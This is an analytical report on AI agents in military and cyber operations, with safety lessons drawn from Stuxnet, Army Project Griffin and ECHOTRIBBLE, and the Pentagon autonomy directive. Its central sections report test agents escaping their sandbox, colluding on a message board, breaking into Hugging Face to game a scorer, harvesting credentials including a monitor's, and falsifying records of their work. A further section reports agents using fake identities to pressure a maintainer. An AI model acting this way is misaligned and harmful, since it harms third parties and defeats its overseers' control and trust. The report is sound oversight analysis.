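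### What carries over to AI agents

*Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) argues that worms should have clear boundaries, check that a target is permitted before acting, and have a kill switch that their operators can use at all times. Applied strictly, the last condition would rule out weapons like Stuxnet, because operators can't trigger a kill switch on a weapon that is running offline. An expiry date and a narrow target check are weaker substitutes, but they work without a connection.

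Similar limits can apply to AI agents. The rule-checking program proposed for headquarters agents could hold a list of approved machines and check it just before any damaging action, the point at which Stuxnet checked its target. The agent's passwords can expire after a day. The failures of 1988 and 2010 are reasons to test each limit separately, on the assumption that some won't work.

An agent built on a large language model is usually easier to stop than a worm. A worm runs on its victims' computers, so cutting its control link leaves it active and beyond its operators' reach. The model behind an agent normally runs on its operators' own computers and sends commands over a network, so switching off the model or cutting the link stops the agent, though any ordinary software it has already planted may keep running. An agent small enough to run inside a closed network would be as hard to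 reach as Stuxnet was.

An AI agent's behaviour is much harder to determine in advance than Stuxnet's. Symantec could work out what Stuxnet would do by analysing its code, and Stuxnet's makers could rehearse the attack on a replica. An agent's steps can vary from run to run, so a successful rehearsal is weaker evidence of what it will do next.

Adams and colleagues also argue that in almost all cases "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". Stuxnet and NotPetya support this, but Stuxnet was smart only in the sense that its designers had written exact conditions into it. Replacing those conditions with a model's judgement could make the weapon less safe. If a model with 99.9% accuracy had decided which of Stuxnet's 100,000 infected computers to damage, it would have chosen about 100 of them wrongly.

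An AI agent's judgement helps in cases its designers didn't foresee. An agent might notice from the file names that a server belongs to a hospital and leave it alone, while a worm would need a rule about hospitals. But an agent with that judgement can also find a way past a boundary, as AI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

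## AI agents in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running the agents to test how well its models could hack. The test was civilian, but the breach matters for military AI because it is the best-documented case of AI agents doing real harm outside their task. Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside investigator have all published detailed accounts, whereas the Pentagon has not released its report on the school in Minab.

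OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's investigation and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse them, and METR says such analysis is often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says it has flagged every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

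### From a hacking test to a real attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to break in and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that block customers' dangerous cyber requests, to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents. Some left their assigned environment and reached the internet. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board by 13 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, more than half of those using the board but at most a few percent of those launched.

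The agents ran code in 41 places on Hugging Face's dataset servers, took passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It could reverse much of the harm by replacing the passwords and rebuilding the affected machines, but it could not undo the copying. One agent also put rows from a private dataset into a public one.

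Most of the trouble began with tasks that the agents could not complete. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, and some of these are probably impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be highly persistent. A commander could create the same conditions by accident, because the person who sets a task often can't tell whether an agent can do it within its limits.

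Early on 11 July one agent found a way into Hugging Face. After another agent repeated the method and shared it, hundreds dropped other work and joined in. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours beforehand and found that over 90% took part. The earlier formula for wrong effects treats errors as independent, but here one agent's error spread to hundreds of others within a day. Supervisors who watched only one agent would have missed most of the attack.

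### Cheating on a test

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt by the models to steal the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face gave the same motive in its timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

METR read the agents' reasoning and reached a different conclusion. It thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

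METR's reading is probably closer to the truth, because it is based on what the agents wrote at the time. But the agents took five datasets that seem to hold test problems and solutions, so some may have been looking for answers too. On either reading, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

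Agents joined the attack knowing it was off limits. METR reports that they described it in their reasoning as outside their task and unethical, and took part because it would help the group's research into cheating.

### Time to stop and time to attribute

The first entry into Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The table measures the other events from that moment.

| Date (UTC) | What happened | Time since first entry |
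|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in an earlier run of the test; staff on call advise that it need not stop | Two weeks before |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, as Hugging Face cuts off access | 2 days 10 hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | 5 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to activity inside its own systems | 8 days 7 hours |
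| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | 8 days 13 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 9 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the link | 10 days |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 46 days |

It therefore took Hugging Face about 58 hours to stop the agents, and their operator about 205 hours. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems. They remained active elsewhere, and on 19 July they broke further into OpenAI's systems. In the five and a half hours between the alert that day and the first attempt to stop them, they read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

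Some of the slowdown at Hugging Face was also luck. Many agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. If those runs had continued, Hugging Face might have faced a larger attack on its second day.

Both companies had earlier warnings. Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the attack, but nobody combined them while it was under way, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze. The attack also happened on a weekend. At OpenAI, staff traced the alert of 27 June to agents using a message board but advised letting the run continue. A human on the loop had noticed the problem and could have stopped the run.

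Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, which came from agents launched later. But a fuller investigation could have uncovered the pattern before OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

The delay was reportedly much longer in another case. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out. By contrast, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. If the Australian government had no earlier sign of the access, it could not check what the agents had seen or protect anyone affected during those 84 days.

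### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar problem that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

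In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It could not approve the change itself, so it created fake identities to pressure a maintainer who could. The maintainer refused, so the human check that stopped the agent came from the intended victim, not the agent's operator. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance kept an attempt from succeeding.

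AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert. But the agents had been misbehaving between 25 and 28 July, so they may have continued for up to three days before AISI stopped them.

Ten of 122 runs is 8%, but this is not the rate at which agents would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt wrongly suggested that the task had no solution within its limits.

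The share also depends on which models AISI tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. If AISI had tested only the first two, the share would have been 13%.

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, so the actions were not independent events. Estimating a field rate would require data from many separate tasks under normal conditions and a record of how long each agent worked. AISI also can't say whether the agents consistently reasoned as if the targets were real.

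The rate in military use would not necessarily be lower. An agent built to attack enemy networks would also need access to outside systems, and its operators would have to remove filters that block hacking. Those conditions are closer to AISI's test than to a customer's use of a chatbot.

### What an adviser would have done

If OpenAI had given the same model no tools, it would have written out each step, and a tester would have decided whether to carry it out. The model would probably still have suggested cheating, but Hugging Face would have been safe unless the tester agreed to enter another company's systems with somebody else's password. Almost anyone could see that this step was wrong, whereas detecting a mistaken name on Lavender's list took investigation.

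Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, including 7,677 on 11 July alone, or 320 an hour. If each review took three minutes, checking that day's actions would have kept 16 reviewers busy around the clock. A human checkpoint at the boundary of the test environment would have needed far fewer people, because blocking the first attempt to leave would have prevented almost all of the actions.

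OpenAI has some evidence for this kind of safeguard. In its coding product, a second model can review actions that need extra permission, then block them or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. In another preliminary experiment, agents using the product's standard instructions and software attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often as agents with simpler instructions. OpenAI ran both tests on its own models after the event, and it doesn't say how often the reviewer would block legitimate work.

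An approval step also has to be one the agent can't bypass. OpenAI had not allowed these agents to use the internet or talk to one another, and they did both. If software enforces approval, an agent that can get past other software barriers may get past that one too. A model that only produces text for a person to read can't bypass approval this way.

Some of the harms would have remained with a text-only adviser:

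- The model could still recommend an attack, and a person with bad intentions could carry it out by hand, though more slowly.
- It could try to persuade the person whose approval it needed. The British agent tried this on a stranger, and an adviser has far more contact with its own reviewer.

An advisory AI with tools for looking things up could do more damage than one without them. In the Hugging Face incident, agents entered two outside accounts only to read them, which is still unauthorised access. They also altered records of their own work. METR found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7%, where the result shown did not come from the command the agent appeared to run. These were small tests meant to fool an automatic scorer. An officer reviewing an agent's recommendation would depend on the same kind of record, so a false entry could lead the officer to approve a bad strike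 even if the checking procedure was sound.

OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about how serious this was. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. They may be describing different logs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

A text-only version would also have defeated part of the test's purpose. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do on their own, which would have been harder with a person approving each step.

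### Who attacked, and how long an answer takes

Schneier thinks that if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, it would have caused an international crisis. He also asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law. People may see the same break-in as an accident or an attack, depending on who owns the agent.

If a military agent did this to a company or hospital in a third country, the lack of an order would be a weak defence, because a state generally answers for what its armed forces do, even when those forces exceed their orders. That principle is largely untested for software that goes beyond its task. Intent would still matter politically, because a government that believes the breach was accidental has less reason to retaliate.

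It is difficult to find out in time what is behind such an attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was responsible. It suggested a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one, and it reported the attack to the police. It did not mention that a laboratory might have lost control of a test.

OpenAI, the operator, also did not know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A government in that position could have sincerely denied responsibility and been wrong, and a correction three days later would have looked like an admission that it had lied. The agents had worked partly through a computer rented by an uninvolved company's customer, so a victim that struck back at that computer could have harmed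 a bystander.

OpenAI discovered its role in the attack partly by cooperating with Hugging Face. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords its investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts this from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. Two rival armed forces would be much less willing to compare stolen passwords or reveal which servers they use.

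Most of the nine-day delay, however, came from poor monitoring. The agents' messages were on OpenAI's own systems throughout, and a military unit that recorded every outside connection and had someone watching could recognise its own agents within minutes.

Explaining the attack took longer than attributing it. METR published its account of the agents' motive 37 days after OpenAI linked them to the attack, with OpenAI's cooperation and access to the agents' reasoning. The account did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that fully investigating such an incident could take weeks or months. Britain and the United States took more than seven months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, although governments also choose when to make such accusations.

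A state under attack may have to decide within hours how to respond. If the other side claimed that an AI agent had acted by mistake, the state would have to judge that claim without the evidence METR had, and a deliberate attacker could make the same claim. A force that uses such agents would need to arrange in advance to keep records and show them to an outsider both sides trust.

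## The US Army's cyber agents: deciding which actions need a person

In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US Army was asking industry for agents to defend its networks. Wayne Sok, an Army product manager for defensive cyber tools, called the breach a "reality check", according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. He wanted agents that respond at machine speed but worried that an enemy could attack the agents themselves.

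Some of the Army's earlier AI tools for cyber work only advised soldiers. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) describes GHOSTCREW, which recommends moves to soldiers who test the Army's defences by playing the attacker, and the soldiers make the final decision. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes a similar tool for defenders that identifies a threat and leaves a soldier to decide how to intercept it. The Army now has to decide which steps an agent may take on its own.

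### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026. Its eight to ten members build agents for specific jobs, such as data engineer or host analyst, and train them to the standard the Army sets for people. By August the command had 17 teams of agents searching the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*.

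Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that month that it had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". In October he said that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", MeriTalk reported.

He may not mean that a person should check every action beforehand. In August he said that humans were "in and on the loop", according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, and in October he described teams of agents that check in with human teams daily. A daily check lets people correct the previous day's actions but not prevent them. That hardly matters while an agent only searches and reports, but it would matter once an agent could change something between checks.

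The command plans to loosen the limits as agents prove reliable. Eubank said none of them "have strayed to this point", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That is somewhat reassuring, particularly as the command has avoided the most powerful commercial models. But the claim depends on the quality of the command's monitoring, and OpenAI took nine days to link its own agents to an attack. Training an agent to a human standard also proves less than training a soldier to the same standard, because agents' abilities are so uneven.

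### A wargame and a sliding scale

On 27 April 2026 the Army invited executives from 14 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to a half-day wargame at the Pentagon (U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026)). In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had become a cyber war, and an enemy's AI attacked Army networks in waves and adapted to each defence.

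Eubank left with 19 points to work on, none of which was a product. He told reporters the biggest was that the command had to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since a force under heavy attack might accept more risk than one at peace.

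On such a scale, an agent might only propose a response in peacetime, block suspicious connections by itself during a crisis, and disconnect whole machines in a war. The Army has not published its levels or said who would declare a change of level. Everyone affected would need to know which level was in force. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 apparently did not know what level of autonomy they were set to.

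The wargame is weak evidence for giving agents more freedom. The organisers did not simulate the attacks in detail. Executives suggested responses and officers questioned them, so nobody measured whether agents would have done better than human defenders. The scenario assumed that people would be too slow. Many of the executives' companies sell such tools, and Amazon Web Services later won a contract in the programme that followed. Their advice may still be right, but the Army would need trials to find out.

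### Project Griffin

That programme, Project Griffin, is the Army's attempt to move from detecting intrusions to responding to them. It attracted 108 submissions in a week, and in October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. The pilot is small, worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

The agents will read data from the Army's network sensors and send commands to existing security software, such as Microsoft Defender. The commands cover seven functions for now, from temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws. Pugh described the goal as an autonomous response "within prescribed parameters of a human operator", which amounts to authorising certain kinds of action in advance.

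According to DefenseScoop, the Army's solicitation lists several safeguards. Administrators must be able to set *confidence thresholds*, which determine how high the system's confidence must be before it responds at a given level. A "master kill switch" must stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function must reverse commands the agents have triggered. The system must also keep a complete record of what it does.

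Detection may not yet be good enough for automatic responses. The Army's existing monitoring system, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%, according to Pugh. That figure is probably the share of attacks it finds, which doesn't include how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a network has 10,000 logins a day, ten of them malicious. A system that finds nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the legitimate logins produces about 100 false alarms a day. These waste analysts' time if the system only alerts people, but if it acts on every alarm, it also cuts off legitimate users about 100 times a day.

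Pugh says agents will respond together with a human operator and "perhaps in the future even autonomously", but policy and legal questions are still open (AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*). Eubank said in October that the main issue was whether people were ready to let the agent act.

### Sorting actions by reversibility

How much human involvement makes sense depends on the action as well as the situation. The table sorts typical cyber actions by whom they affect and whether anyone can undo them. The last column is a suggestion, not Army policy.

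| Action | Who feels the effect | Can somebody undo it? | Reasonable human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | The analyst who reads it | Yes, apart from the time it took | None needed beforehand |
| Block a connection | People using that connection | Yes, within seconds, though messages arrive late | Advance authorisation, with an automatic expiry |
| Isolate a machine (cut it off from the network) | Its users and everyone who relies on it | Reconnecting is quick, but the lost time is permanent | Advance authorisation for ordinary machines, approval for vital ones |
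| Delete data | The data's owner and everyone who needs it | Only with a good backup | Approval each time |
| Act on a foreign network | The enemy, and perhaps civilians or other countries | Often not, because the attacker may lose access | Approval each time, or narrow limits set before release |

Actions in the same row can differ in severity. Blocking one website for an hour is trivial, while blocking the only link to a ship at sea is closer to isolating the whole ship. Deleting an intruder's program can also destroy evidence of how the intruder got in. Moving the file to a locked folder would stop the program just as well and keep a copy.

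Patching, which Griffin includes, is harder to undo than blocking but easier to undo than deleting. Technicians can usually restore the earlier version of a program, but if a patch breaks software on 5,000 computers, they may need days to do it.

### One isolation that works and one that doesn't

In an invented example, a laptop at a supply depot starts trying an administrator's password on 300 other machines at 02:00. The agent estimates a 95% chance that this is an intrusion and isolates the laptop within five seconds. An analyst reviews the case 20 minutes later, finds that somebody stole the password, changes the password and wipes the laptop.

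If the agent had only raised an alert, the intruder would have had 20 minutes before the analyst looked. If each machine under the intruder's control took over another every five minutes, one machine would have become 16 in that time. If the agent had acted on a false alarm, one night-shift clerk would have been without a laptop for 20 minutes.

The next afternoon, a brigade headquarters moves to escape shelling. The computer that handles its artillery requests reconnects through a satellite link it has never used before and logs in to dozens of servers at once to catch up. The agent again estimates a 95% chance of an intruder and isolates the computer. An infantry company under attack then asks for artillery fire, but the request doesn't get through. The headquarters staff first blame the satellite link. After 12 minutes they reach the network's defenders by radio, and an analyst restores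 the connection in seconds.

The undo function worked, but the company had still lost 12 minutes of artillery fire. The kill switch would not have helped, because it stops pending actions and this one had already happened.

The agent was equally sure both times, so a single confidence threshold for the whole network would treat the two machines alike. A better threshold takes account of what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *D* the harm an intruder does if the agent waits for an analyst, and *W* the harm of wrongly isolating the machine until an analyst restores it. Acting at once does less expected harm when

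*p × D > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (D + W)*

For the depot laptop, *W* might be a hundredth of *D*, so the agent should act on any alarm with more than about a 1% chance of being real. For the artillery computer, suppose a commander thinks losing it needlessly for 12 minutes is 30 times as bad as leaving an intruder on it for 12 minutes. The threshold is then about 97%, so an agent that was 95% sure should have called a person.

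This rule depends on accurate confidence estimates. Of every 100 alarms that the agent rates at 95%, about 95 should be real. An agent tested mostly on office traffic could be wrong much more often when it monitors traffic from a headquarters on the move.

The formula also applies to the Army's sliding scale. War makes it more harmful to leave an intruder alone and more harmful to isolate a system by mistake. If both harms grow tenfold, the threshold stays the same. Higher stakes alone therefore don't justify giving agents more freedom in wartime.

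A better reason is that alerts pile up during a heavy attack. Ten analysts who spend 15 minutes on each alert clear 40 an hour, so the last of 1,000 alerts waits 25 hours. An intruder can spread quietly during that wait, but a unit cut off by mistake will complain, if it can, and analysts can deal with it first.

The Army could also make wrong isolations less harmful. It could list machines that only a person may isolate, or let the agent cut every connection except the one that carries artillery requests. It could make each isolation expire after ten minutes unless somebody renews it, although an intruder who waited would then get back in. These measures matter more because an enemy who learns what triggers an isolation could provoke one to disconnect a headquarters just before an attack.

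### ECHOTRIBBLE

Army Cyber Command also wants agents that attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept on 19 October 2026, reports on documents that the command had sent to possible contractors. The documents describe a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would move through a network on their own and "neutralize" targets.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE, its plan for autonomous AI agents*, a question-and-answer document for contractors gives offensive missions as the main focus. It explains that neutralizing could mean "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". A server disabled for an hour comes back by itself, but deleted files may be gone for good. An agent with approval to "neutralize" a server would have no instruction about which to choose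 unless the mission orders gave one.

In one example from the Army's slides, as Stanciuc describes them, the software starts on a single laptop. It looks for other devices on the laptop's network, then builds a version of itself to suit each one, whether iPad, Mac or Windows computer. Like Stuxnet, it would spread by copying itself. It would also have to work on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks.

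None of the published descriptions of the agents includes a point at which a person approves a particular action inside the enemy's network. On an air-gapped system, nobody outside could give that approval. According to a project page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Operators could set triggers beforehand that determine what and where the agents attack, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

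A commander would presumably still approve each mission, and the Army may have rules that it did not send to contractors. The command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber weapons, so it would not determine which actions need a person.

Eubank's statement that all work has a human in the loop is consistent with these plans, because he was describing agents already in use and nobody has reported a working version of ECHOTRIBBLE. The statement would stop being true if the Army fielded the tool as described. The Army's slides give a planned prototype date of about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. That date looks unrealistic because the Army chose one bid on 8 October and had not yet announced a contract.

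The safeguards that the Army wants for Project Griffin are largely missing from the public plans for ECHOTRIBBLE. Griffin has to keep a full record, while ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would report back as little as possible and delete themselves when they finished, because any message or leftover file could expose the operation. But this secrecy leaves the fewest safeguards on the actions that are hardest to reverse. If an agent damaged a hospital by mistake, the Army might have no record to help it find out why or persuade another government that it was an accident.

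### Whether human speed is too slow

Eubank argues that telling staff to "patch faster" is unrealistic because AI finds and attacks weaknesses faster than people can repair them. In Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), he says that if AI only helps people do their work, "we're going to be more behind than we believe".

Agents can remove some of the delay without being allowed to act. An agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. But faster analysis doesn't help if an intruder takes over a new machine every five minutes and the analyst is asleep. The Army's argument for letting agents act is strong for blocking connections and isolating ordinary machines.

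The argument for letting agents act without approval is much weaker for attacks. A defender has to respond when the intruder arrives, but an attacker usually chooses the moment and can often wait an hour for approval. A better reason to let an attacking agent act alone is that it may have no link to its operators, like the Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after losing contact. That is a reason to set narrow limits before release, but it does not show that the agent's judgement can replace a person's.

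Critics doubt that judgement. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, says the military trusts a 19-year-old corporal with live rounds partly because the corporal knows enough about the world to recognise a bad idea. He says current public AI can't do that. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, worries about the damage an agent could do on the way to its target. An enemy may be running its operation from inside an American water utility's computers, and an agent that pursues it there could shut down the utility too (Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*). A target check like Stuxnet's could reduce this risk, but only if the agent can't get around it.

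Some of the doubt comes from inside the Army. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, says that agents are developing faster than the means to use them responsibly, a gap it calls a "control deficit". It also cites an autonomous cyber attack in September 2025 as evidence that the threat is already real, so the paper supports both the Army's urgency and the critics' caution.

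Speed can also be dangerous. According to a policy argument in The Cipher Brief, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds when one side's AI reacts to the other's. The risk is small when an agent blocks a connection on the Army's own network, because the enemy loses only that connection. It is greater when an agent deletes files on a foreign server. If the other side's agents can also retaliate without approval, the two sides could exchange several attacks before either government knew about the first.

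## Rules that draw the line at action

The Army's planned attack agents would choose and disable targets by themselves, but the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to them. The directive covers only weapons, and its strictest rules apply to those that can attack a target no person has selected. Most software that recommends targets, plans operations or attacks networks falls outside the directive.

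The U.S. Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012, and the current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive sets conditions that weapons have to meet. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the current version and a co-author of the aircraft experiments described earlier, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

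### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets by itself. It still counts as autonomous if a human supervises it, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode qualifies even though its crew can abort an interceptor.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the munition.

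A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group of targets, but a model of tank does not. Authorising a whole class of targets in advance therefore doesn't count as selecting them. By this test, the HARM missile is semi-autonomous and the Harpy, which finds radars to attack on its own, is autonomous.

In practice, the difference can be just a setting or an order. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security. The directive partly addresses this by treating any weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous. But it classifies weapons by how the Pentagon intends them to function, so a weapon that could select its own targets still counts as semi-autonomous if it isn't intended to do so.

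### Human judgment and the senior review

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to launch an autonomous weapon. This flexibility is useful in missile defence, but it also makes the standard hard to violate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability risks of autonomous weapons.

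Other requirements are more specific. Weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off or ask an operator before continuing. The Pentagon must also reduce the risk of attacks on the wrong people or objects to an acceptable level, not the lowest possible level, which would require never attacking.

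Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part both times. The officials check, among other things, the test results, the legal review and whether engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. How often a weapon with monthly software updates is reviewed therefore depends largely on how officials interpret "substantially".

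Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The second exemption describes what Patriot was doing when it shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. The need for speed justifies letting such a weapon fire by itself, but it doesn't explain the exemption from senior review, which takes place long before any attack. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

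The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI policy, calls for the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

### Which systems the directive covers

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and any system that isn't a weapon system. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. The directive binds only American forces, so the table shows how it would treat American equivalents of the Israeli and Ukrainian systems.

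| System | Treatment under Directive 3000.09 | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Target recommender, such as Lavender | Probably outside, because it is not a weapon system | The law of war and the Pentagon's general AI guidelines |
| Command assistant, such as Agent Network | Outside when it drafts orders or tasks unarmed sensors | The same |
| Drone that completes an attack on a target its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous, so it needs testing and a legal review but no senior review | The law of war |
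| Cyber agent, such as ECHOTRIBBLE | Outside, even if it selects and attacks targets alone | The law of war and separate cyber policies |

The same function can fall on either side of the boundary. A tank computer that highlights possible targets for the gunner is part of a weapon system, and the Pentagon must test it under realistic conditions. The directive probably requires no test for headquarters software that ranks 37,000 people as possible targets.

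The rules cover the drone, including the requirement to break off or ask an operator if the attack is no longer going as intended. Once jamming has cut its link, the drone can't contact an operator, so it has to break off by itself. A drone that simply follows a shape until impact would struggle to do that.

CSIS argues that officials still apply the definition to the drone or munition, although the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software that directs the weapon. It proposes covering any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It then describes this proposal as covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is broader. The proposal itself would not cover Lavender or Maven as long as a person orders each strike. The broader description would cover both, along with a command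 assistant that sent away the unit protecting an attacking force.

CSIS wants the wider definition partly so that American forces can adopt autonomy faster. The Trump administration also wants faster adoption, and on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

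### Two years more of talks in Geneva

International negotiators have drawn nearly the same line. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The weapons under discussion select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Software that only recommends a target is therefore outside the talks.

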